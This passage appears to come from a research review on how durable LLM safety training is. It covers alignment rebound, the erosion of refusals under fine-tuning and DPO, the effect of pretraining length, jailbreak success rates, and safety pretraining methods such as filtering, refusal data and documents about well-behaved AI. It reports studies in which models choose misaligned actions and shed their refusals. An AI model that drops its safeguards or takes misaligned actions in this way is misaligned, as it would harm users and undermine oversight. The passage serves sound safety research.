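The second experiment tests rebound, a quick return to pretrained behaviour when someone fine-tunes a model in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of each answer. They repeated the test with film reviews, training the models to write positive reviews and then negative ones, and measured the share of positive reviews.

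Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep part to rebound, when the model is far from its pretrained behaviour, and the flat part to resistance, when it is close again. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first. On film reviews, the pattern also appeared when Ji and colleagues used direct preference optimisation for the second stage, when they trained on negative reviews first, and in a 72-billion-parameter model.

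The steep start can be explained without a pull from pretraining. A safer model has more safety to lose, and an unsafe example produces a larger update when the model assigns a very low probability to the unsafe reply. Neither point explains why the models with the most safety training ended up the least safe, which is the most surprising part of the result.

### The TinyLlama test

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining length by repeating the rebound experiment on checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining lost safety faster when fine-tuning on unsafe replies began, then declined more slowly. The film-review test showed the same order. An appendix adds checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens for film reviews only, and rebound was again faster after more pretraining. The abstract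 of the published version, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), presents this as a general finding that elasticity increases with pretraining data.

The late checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as token count. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the rate this schedule implies at each checkpoint.

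| Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Scheduled learning rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 90 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews |
| 0.5 trillion | 450 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews |
| 1.0 trillion | 900 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews |
| 2.0 trillion | 1,800 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews, safety |
| 2.5 trillion | 2,300 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews, safety |
| 3.0 trillion | 2,700 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | film reviews, safety |

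Between the first and last checkpoints in the safety test, the number of tokens rose by half while the learning rate fell by more than two thirds. The falling learning rate could produce the whole result, because a lower rate lets a model become sharper and so easier to change. The 2.0-trillion-token checkpoint also differs from a model whose training was scheduled to end at 2.0 trillion tokens. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine schedule performs worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point.

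The extra training also added little new text. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 950 billion tokens roughly three times, so the half-trillion tokens between one late checkpoint and the next were largely repeats. The theorem is about dataset size, and it isn't clear whether a third pass through the same text should count as more data.

Token count is easier to separate from learning rate in the early checkpoints. From 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens, the amount of training rose tenfold while the scheduled learning rate fell by only about a fifth. Faster rebound over that range is therefore better evidence that token count matters, but it was measured in the tone of film reviews, not in safety behaviour.

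Both ranges come from a single training run with known faults. The TinyLlama team reported in a notice that a bug kept about 35% of the data from loading correctly, and that they went back to the 1-trillion-token checkpoint and continued with corrected code. Zhang and colleagues also mention problems with the learning-rate scheduler, so the actual learning rates may differ from those in the table. They later trained a new version from scratch with the faults fixed, and it scored slightly higher on common-sense tests after 2 trillion tokens than the original had after 3 trillion. The token count is therefore a poor measure of how much useful pretraining this model received.

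### An independent test of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound in other models. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on up to 8,192 safe replies and then on unsafe ones, repeating this with three random seeds. Safety quickly fell back to about its starting level. Models that had learned to give bad advice also recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. Huang and colleagues describe the rebound as equally rapid regardless of how long the first stage lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found a faster return after more safety training.

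Huang and colleagues also offer a different explanation. They split each change in safety into a driving force, which comes from the new training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current replies. For one-token replies and examples that don't influence one another, the rebound force is

−*p* Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*) Σ*b*ⱼ²,

where *p* is the probability of a safe reply, *a*ᵢ is the share of safe replies that use wording *i*, and *b*ⱼ is the share of unsafe replies that use wording *j*. A negative value pushes the model towards unsafe replies.

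Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the unsafe replies are spread evenly over 100 wordings. If the model always refuses in the same words, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If it refuses in ten equally common ways, Σ*a*ᵢ² drops to 0.1 and the force weakens to about −0.09, so varied refusals should last longer.

They tested this by training models on four sets of safe replies to the same requests: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary replies written by another model, and those replies rewritten in ten styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on less varied replies lost it faster. This held even when the later training used harmless general instructions, so the result is relevant to ordinary customers as well as to deliberate misuse.

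The size of the pretraining dataset doesn't appear in this formula. Pretraining influences the model's replies and how examples affect one another, but a model could rebound strongly without a large pretraining dataset pulling it back. Rebound alone is therefore not evidence that more pretraining makes safety less durable. Huang and colleagues did not vary the length of pretraining.

They also found that the models did not fully return to their earlier state. They took versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety had fallen back to the base model's level and measured how well these versions predicted the original safe replies. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the base model, −1.15 for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training before the reversal, and −1.04 for one that had received 1,024. Although their behaviour had fully reverted, these models could still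 compress the safety data into fewer bits than the base model could, which is the measure Ji and colleagues use in their theory. Models with more safety training before the reversal also relearned safe behaviour faster, much as a few safety examples had restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

### A long run on harmless data

Rebound experiments usually train a model to do the opposite of what it has just learned. The theorem applies more broadly, to any new data, which should disturb safety training far more than it disturbs pretraining. Harmless data is a better test of this because it does not reward unsafe replies.

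Bach and colleagues found some movement towards pretrained behaviour in this case. They fine-tuned models on the harmless examples that pushed the weights hardest and on those that pushed them moderately. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower means more similar) between each fine-tuned model and both of its earlier versions.

| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained version | Divergence from safety-trained version |
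|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | middling push | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | strongest push | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | middling push | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strongest push | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The examples that damaged safety more left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their safety-trained ones. But even after the most damaging examples, Llama was still much more like its safety-trained version than its pretrained one. Training on harmless examples can move a model part of the way back towards its pretrained behaviour, and how far depends on the examples.

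In a longer experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* found no return to the pretrained models' behaviour. The researchers had trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed in what their pretraining data contained about AI systems. After post-training, they fine-tuned each model on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. At intervals, they gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each chose the misaligned one. All four models generally stayed at the rates they had reached after post-training, and the researchers conclude that this run shows no evidence of elasticity.

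Fine-tuning could change the models' choices. Fine-tuning on harmful advice, which had caused emergent misalignment in all four models, also made them choose the misaligned action much more often. The content of the new data mattered much more than its presence, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which any unrelated data has the same effect.

The ratio of pretraining to post-training data, *k*, might explain the difference from Ji and colleagues' results. The four models had about 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining and about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning, so *k* was roughly 140. Safety examples made up about 7% of the fine-tuning conversations. Counting only those examples, and assuming they were of average length, *k* was about 2,000. TinyLlama was fine-tuned on at most 10,000 safe examples after up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. At 100 tokens per example,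 *k* would be about 3 million. If the pull toward earlier behaviour grows with *k*, it could be strong in TinyLlama and too weak to notice in the larger models.

The theorem may also not apply to the long fine-tuning run, because it requires much less new data than safety data, and the run's 728 million tokens are more than twice the estimated 280 million tokens of safety examples. Still, a pull that disappears as fine-tuning gets longer would matter less to developers than one that accumulates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models became safer again on later passes through harmless data, whereas a steady pull towards pretraining should have made them less safe.

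The two groups also measured different things. A model that picks the better of two written options might still answer a dangerous request when it has to write its own reply. The new training data also contained multiple-choice questions, which may have helped keep answers in that format stable. The long run included no count of refusals, so it is evidence against a general return to pretrained behaviour but doesn't rule out a loss of refusals. Each model also came from a single pretraining run of about 80 tokens per parameter, far less than TinyLlama's 1,800 to 2,700 in the safety test. If elasticity appears only after very long pretraining, these models would not have shown it.

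## What happens to refusals when the pretraining budget changes?

Very few researchers have given the same safety training to checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and compared the results. In the most direct comparison, which used a 1-billion-parameter model, refusals survived later training better after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 49 billion. In a 32-billion-parameter model, two checkpoints only 0.4 trillion tokens apart gave very different results, and further pretraining did not make safety training more robust. The direct evidence doesn't show that longer pretraining alone makes refusals more brittle, but it is too limited to rule this out.

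### One model with six endings

The 1-billion-parameter comparison comes from an experiment on a slightly different question. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether the last text a model sees in pretraining affects how it responds to post-training. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B from about 49 billion tokens into its pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text:

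- ordinary web pages selected for educational value
- web pages selected by a different filter
- writing about how AI systems should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text.

All six branches then received the same post-training. SFT used 100,000 instructions, some of them harmful requests paired with refusals. DPO used 60,000 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset that mainly rewards helpfulness. Lu and colleagues ran the post-training three times with different random seeds.

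They measured refusal erosion from SFT to DPO. A branch's protection is the web branch's erosion minus its own:

protection = erosion of the web branch − erosion of the other branch.

Comparing only the final refusal rates would mix up a branch's initial refusal rate with how much of it the branch lost.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two also scored about the same on general knowledge and instruction following, so a developer testing them at this stage would have seen no reason to prefer either. They diverged after DPO, as the table shows. It gives erosion in percentage points and excludes test prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

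| Harmful requests from | Web branch | Safety-text branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety also weakened refusals. Lu and colleagues trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

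The result also held in a different model, Pythia-1B. Starting from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens, the web branch lost 25.3 points under DPO and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. The safety-text branch started lower, at 79.6% against 84.3%, but finished higher, at 69.1% against 59.0%.

Most of the other kinds of text gave little or no protection. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, for unclear reasons. The writing about AI behaviour contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, but it helped on two sets of requests and hurt on the third. This suggests that the safety-text branch was probably not just repeating phrases it had memorised. DPO moved the weights of both main branches by the same amount, about 0.17% of their size, so the safety-text branch did not keep its refusals by changing less.

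The protection depended on the safety text coming last. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches, each on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, the branch trained on the safety text last lost 20.9 points, and the branch trained on it first lost 35.9. Training on a relatively small amount of ordinary text afterward was enough to remove the benefit.

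### Were the lost refusals worth keeping?

Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. Phrase matching can miscount refusals, but its labels matched those of WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, on 97% to 99% of replies. On a wider set of five tests, protection averaged 9.3 points when measured by phrase matching and 8.2 when measured by WildGuard.

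A more serious problem is that the safety-text branch also kept refusals it should have dropped. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the five tests, consists of harmless or borderline requests that look dangerous. Protection on this test was 13.5 points by keyword, as large as on any of the harmful sets, so part of what DPO removed from the web branch was excessive caution. The over-refusal gap almost disappeared when the researchers lowered the DPO learning rate, and it was absent in Pythia.

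WildGuard's ratings of whether replies were harmful, rather than whether they were refusals, showed at most a weak difference between the two branches. A 1-billion-parameter model that stops refusing may simply give a useless answer, so refusal erosion in these models is a much better measure of how well a trained behaviour lasts than of how dangerous the model has become. The safety-text branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four general tests.

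### The same window after more pretraining

To see whether the protection depends on how much pretraining came before, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They kept the final window at 500 million tokens. Protection averaged 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. (The 9.1 is slightly higher than the 8.2 above because these averages include the overlapping prompts.)

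These figures are differences between two branches, so protection can shrink either because the safety text has less effect or because the web branch loses less to begin with. A decline in protection therefore doesn't by itself show that longer pretraining makes safety weaker.

Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to relative dose, meaning the size of the window as a share of the pretraining before it. They tested this by going back to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shrinking the window.

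| Pretraining before the window | Window | Relative dose | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | clear effect |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | near zero |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

If only the relative dose mattered, windows with the same share should give the same protection, and the results are compatible with that. At a share of about 0.01%, protection was close to zero from both starting points. At about 0.1%, protection was clear from the early checkpoint. From the later one it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero.

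The control doesn't prove that relative dose is the whole explanation, because a smaller window also contains less safety text. Five million tokens may be too little to teach a model much, no matter how long it has trained. A stronger test would keep the relative dose at 1% after 4 trillion tokens, which would require a window of about 40 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of distinct safety text, which they repeated to fill the 500-million-token window.

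After 4 trillion tokens, there may also have been little loss for safety text to prevent. At the early checkpoint, it prevented about a quarter of the web branch's loss. A quarter of a much smaller loss would be a few points at most, which would be hard to distinguish from the measured 0.5.

### How much did the web branch lose?

The web branch is the better test of whether pretraining length matters, because it never received the special safety text. Lu and colleagues report how much its refusals eroded only for the 49-billion-token start. For the 504-billion-token start, they report only the difference between the branches. For the 4-trillion-token start, they report refusal rates after DPO but not before.

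Those final rates still limit how far refusal could have fallen. If a model refuses 84.7% of requests after DPO, its refusal rate cannot have dropped by more than 15.3 points, even if it refused every request beforehand.

| Harmful requests from | Loss after 49 billion tokens | Final refusal rate after 4 trillion | Largest possible loss after 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 99.7% | 0.3 points |
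| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 70.9% | 29.1 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 84.7% | 15.3 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 85.1% | 14.9 points |

The late checkpoint lost less on all three sets, and less than half as much on average. If it had started at 89.5%, as the early one did, its average loss would have been 4.4 points. The gap is smallest on BeaverTails, where the comparison is also least exact because the two columns probably use slightly different prompts. In this experiment, increasing pretraining more than 80-fold made refusals more durable.

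The 4-trillion-token checkpoint had trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. That is well beyond the point where Springer and colleagues saw OLMo-1B get worse after fine-tuning, so a lack of overtraining does not obviously explain the good result.

Learning rate is a possible confound, but it probably counted against the late checkpoint. Lu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the final window and describe the same SFT and DPO for every start. However, the original pretraining run had lowered its learning rate by the time it reached 4 trillion tokens. Rofin and colleagues found that this kind of decay makes models sharper and more prone to forgetting. The decay should therefore have made the late checkpoint lose more refusals, and it may have hidden part of the benefit of the extra tokens.

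The final window also had an effect. A copy of the early checkpoint that went to SFT without it lost 37.8 points under DPO, compared with 32.2 for the web branch. The window added only one per cent more pretraining, so its length alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The choice of web pages or the window's learning rate may have contributed.

The effect of starting refusal is harder to rule out. The limit of 14.9 points holds whatever the late checkpoint's refusal rate was after SFT, but two models with the same refusal rate can assign different probabilities to refusing. In these tests, the model always chose its most probable next token, so a refusal with a probability of 0.55 counted the same as one with a probability of 0.99. If DPO lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in both cases, the first probability drops to 0.31 and the refusal disappears, while the second drops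 only to 0.97 and the refusal remains.

The late checkpoint may therefore have learned to refuse more firmly during SFT, rather than being better at resisting the changes from DPO. That would still be good news for developers. Recording the probability of a refusal before and after DPO would distinguish between these explanations.

The early checkpoint was also a very weak model. After post-training, the web branch scored 25.8% on MMLU, little better than guessing, so its fragile refusals are not surprising. Usable figures exist for only two budgets, so durability could also have peaked at 1 or 2 trillion tokens and then begun to fall. The missing figures for 504 billion tokens would not settle this, because the decline that Springer and colleagues found began much later.

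DPO was also a gentle test. Springer and colleagues found that the harm from overtraining takes more pretraining to appear when the later changes to a model are small. In the TinyLlama test, where the later training used unsafe replies, safety fell faster at first in checkpoints with more pretraining. The DPO and TinyLlama results could both be right if long pretraining helps refusals survive ordinary preference training but not training that directly opposes them. They also come from different models, each with a single pretraining run.

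### How much do pretraining runs differ by chance?

Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds but did not repeat the pretraining, so the variation they report excludes any chance differences between pretraining runs.

This luck can have a large effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 models with 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining text, all pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on harmful requests reworded to get past refusals.

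Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was only 0.811 for models built on separate runs over the same text. Reusing the original seed for the second run improved the match only slightly, probably because small differences in hardware calculations add up over training.

The overall failure rate also varied, with a single model typically differing by 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining text. The protection of 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens is smaller than that, so we can conclude very little from it. The gap in the web branch's losses is at least 17 points, about five times the typical difference, so chance is a less likely explanation. The comparison is rough because Chang and colleagues used reworded requests and tested models once, after all their post-training, instead of measuring how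 much refusal each lost.

### Sudden changes in a larger model

Checkpoints from a single run can differ greatly too. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simple tests to track whether Olmo 3 models follow a superficial pattern or do the task. In one test, the prompt lists sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gives a sum that breaks the sequence. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

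Wen and colleagues then chose two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on these tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. They fine-tuned each on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. To measure depth, they tested whether each model would stay safe when its reply had already begun with harmful content. The 4.5-trillion-token model stayed safe 53% of the time, and the 4.9-trillion-token model 21%.

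The drop after 9% more pretraining is probably larger than a randomly chosen pair of checkpoints would show, because the researchers picked these two for being so different. They also tested nearby checkpoints and the final ones from pretraining and midtraining, and the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint was still the most robust. Further training improved performance on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data without making the safety training deeper.

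Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest pretraining data determines which one prevails. When they continued pretraining on data selected to favour one or the other, the model's behaviour on the sums became stable in the intended direction. The fine-tuning result fits this account, but they did not test it by changing the data before safety training. Lu and colleagues did change the latest data in their order experiment, and this also affected what happened in post-training.

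These swings are a problem for any study that compares only a few checkpoints, including the comparison of 49 billion and 4 trillion tokens. A difference between two checkpoints may reflect the data each was trained on most recently. Emergent misalignment varied in the same way. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly over pretraining. Reliable evidence that pretraining length has an effect would require many checkpoints and a trend larger than the swings between neighbouring ones.

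Wen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again after safety training, so their results concern the depth of that training but not its durability under further fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about 150 tokens per parameter, far fewer than are used for small overtrained models.

### Studies that come close

Several other groups have tracked safety-related signals through pretraining without giving each checkpoint safety training. An early example, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of 360 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Amber model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used probes to tell true statements from false ones in Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.151 at the end of the main stage,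 and to 0.111 in the released base model. The information a model needs to behave well may therefore become easier to extract as pretraining continues, but safety training won't necessarily use it.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits such as flattery also appear early in pretraining, in the activations of Olmo 3 and Apertus checkpoints. These early directions still influenced the finished chat models, though directions from later Apertus checkpoints generally had more effect.

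*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for a forerunner of refusal in 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining and compared its direction with the one that controls refusals after post-training. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Across these checkpoints, more pretraining did not bring the base model closer to the final refusal mechanism, so post-training had to build most of it. The similarity could have changed earlier in pretraining.

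*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the released Olmo 3 7B models from each stage of post-training. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0% in the base model, 3.0% after SFT for ordinary chat, and 3.9% in the final version. On a second test, the shares at the same stages were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the share in both the chat and the reasoning versions, so safety also erodes between post-training stages in a larger model pretrained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The increases are small compared with the 32.2-point loss in OLMo-2-1B, but the post-training data and the measures also differed.

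*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* measures safety after a further round of harmless fine-tuning, but its experiments vary the point at which safety data enters pretraining, not the length of pretraining.

No published study appears to have given the same safety training to successive checkpoints of SmolLM3, Apertus or Amber and then measured refusals. For Pythia, the only work is by Lu and colleagues, who started from a single checkpoint. Qi and colleagues' EvoLM models would suit such a test because they were pretrained on different budgets and each completed its own learning-rate schedule, but the group measured language modelling and reasoning, not safety.

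## Does safety material placed in pretraining last longer?

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse, using very little data. If that is why later fine-tuning undoes refusals, teaching safe behaviour during pretraining could help, since that is when the model learns nearly everything else. Researchers call this safety pretraining.

In most experiments so far, models with safety material in their pretraining kept more of their safe behaviour after harmless fine-tuning. But the models were small, their pretraining was short by current standards, and few of the experiments tested whether the same material would have worked as well in post-training.

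Developers can change the pretraining text in four ways:

- *Remove harmful text*, so that the model never learns from it.
- *Rewrite it*, keeping the facts but explaining the harm.
- *Add examples of good conduct*, such as conversations in which someone declines a harmful request and gives a reason.
- *Add text about how AI systems behave*, such as stories in which an AI could deceive its developers and chooses not to.

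### Removing harmful text

Filtering works well when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on biological facts related to weapons.

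Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on these facts. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a forbidden topic. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, over ten times as many as models protected only in post-training.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same contrast after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The filtered model's accuracy on the biology facts rose from 24.6% to 25.2%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3% in a model that had learned the facts and then had them suppressed in post-training.

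Fine-tuning on unrelated text cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. Refusal, however, is a behavior the model has to learn. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models chat training, so their results do not cover refusals. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

Filtering harmful pages out of pretraining data does not seem to help refusals on its own. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on about 600 billion tokens. They gave every model the same post-training, including safety examples, and then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics. After that, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained only on pages scored 0. Maini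 and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The gap is only five points, though, and could be partly due to chance.

A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li and colleagues, showed this with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Stating that drug B causes heart failure counts as a useful warning, but naming drug B when asked how to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers removed every statement that went from a bad effect to its cause, then pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest and taught it to refuse. After fine-tuning on harmless questions of the same form, such as which drug lowers blood pressure, the model answered 43.2% of the harmful questions. Removing all mention of bad effects brought this close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary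 questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

### Rewriting it and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues got better results by changing harmful pages instead of deleting them. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages, scored 1 to 3, into about 100 billion tokens of text in forms such as a classroom lesson or a parent answering a child's question. They turned the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote those conversations as educational articles about ethics. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning as the researchers added each kind of text.

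| Pretraining text | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Harmless pages only | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

All the models the researchers compared had low attack success rates before the mathematics fine-tuning. The safety material therefore made refusals more durable, which the researchers would have missed if they had tested the models only right after safety training.

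The experiment does not show that this material had to be in pretraining. The model pretrained on unfiltered text never saw the refusal conversations or the ethics articles at any stage, so its safety training was smaller overall as well as later. A fairer comparison would give that model the same texts after pretraining. The researchers also added the materials in a fixed order, so the 5.1-point gain from the ethics articles might have been larger or smaller without the refusal conversations.

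Rewriting does not always help. In the artificial drug world, Li and colleagues reworded each harmful statement to call the effect dangerous, but kept the link between the drug and the effect. After harmless fine-tuning, the model answered 62.0% of the harmful questions.

### Labels and verdicts

A developer can leave harmful text in place and label it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, covering 5% of positions, so that the model learned to predict the marker in harmful text. When the model wrote its replies, a search method called SafeBeam kept several possible continuations at each step and dropped the half in which the marker was most likely to come next. Attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning was 8.4% with the marker, the rewritten text and SafeBeam combined.

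Adding the marker only in post-training gave about 30%, so earlier placement did better here, though it also involved far more marked text. SafeBeam protects a model only while the developer controls how the model generates text, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave SafeBeam out.

Li and colleagues placed the labels more regularly. They divided web text into passages of about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. The text ended after an unsafe label, which taught the model to stop there too. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in post-training. After the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, almost no attacks on it succeeded.

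Two aids from the developer contributed to that result. The researchers mixed about 30 of the model's post-training examples into the mathematics data and started each reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these aids, attack success rose to 20.75%. A model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training also stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. Including verdicts in pretraining helped when the fine-tuning data was harmful. It also helped the model recognise unsafe replies, of which it caught 91.2%, compared with 80.4% when verdicts appeared only in post-training.

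### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. The researchers generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for some of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option in two-option scenarios before post-training.

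| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the new documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote about 2,800 new documents showing good behavior for each scenario in the first column, so a model could have done well on those scenarios by learning the answers. The second column shows the same improvement on scenarios with no matching documents, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

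After identical post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unfiltered data. However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. Post-training that covered those two topics might have closed much of the gap. The models' choices also stayed broadly stable when they were later fine-tuned on harmless data to test elasticity, though that test did not count refusals.

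### The cost in ability and over-refusal

These changes to pretraining did little harm to general ability. The tests differ between studies, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Study and change | Standard model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, rewriting, refusals and ethics | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| Li and colleagues, verdicts | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, well-behaved AI throughout | 49% | 45% |
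| *Alignment Pretraining*, well-behaved AI only at the end | 49% | 47% |

Scores on some tests dropped by more than the average. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% for the model given the new documents throughout pretraining. The researchers did only one pretraining run of each kind, so they could not tell how much of this drop was chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering out biology.

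It is less clear whether safety pretraining causes over-refusal. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and safety pretraining did not make the models refuse more of them. Li and colleagues then tested Maini and colleagues' released model, SafeLM, on ordinary requests. It replied helpfully to 88.7%, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for Li and colleagues' own model with verdicts. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the standard model 27.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to severe over-refusal, but SafeLM also had different post-training, which could explain part of the difference.

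Shang and colleagues report a much larger loss of ability. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four ability tests, against 48.0% for SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model with the same design. But Hugging Face trained SmolLM2-1.7B on about 11 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times as many as SafeLM had. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, SafeLM scored 26.6%, and the unfiltered model that Maini and colleagues trained for the same length of time scored 27.4%. The shorter pretraining therefore explains most of the gap, at least on that test.

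### Why early exposure could make a behaviour last

The benefit of early exposure extends beyond safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied it with texts about music and chemistry and with general instructions. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in from none to all of a smaller music collection. They next trained each model on the music collection until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on chemistry.

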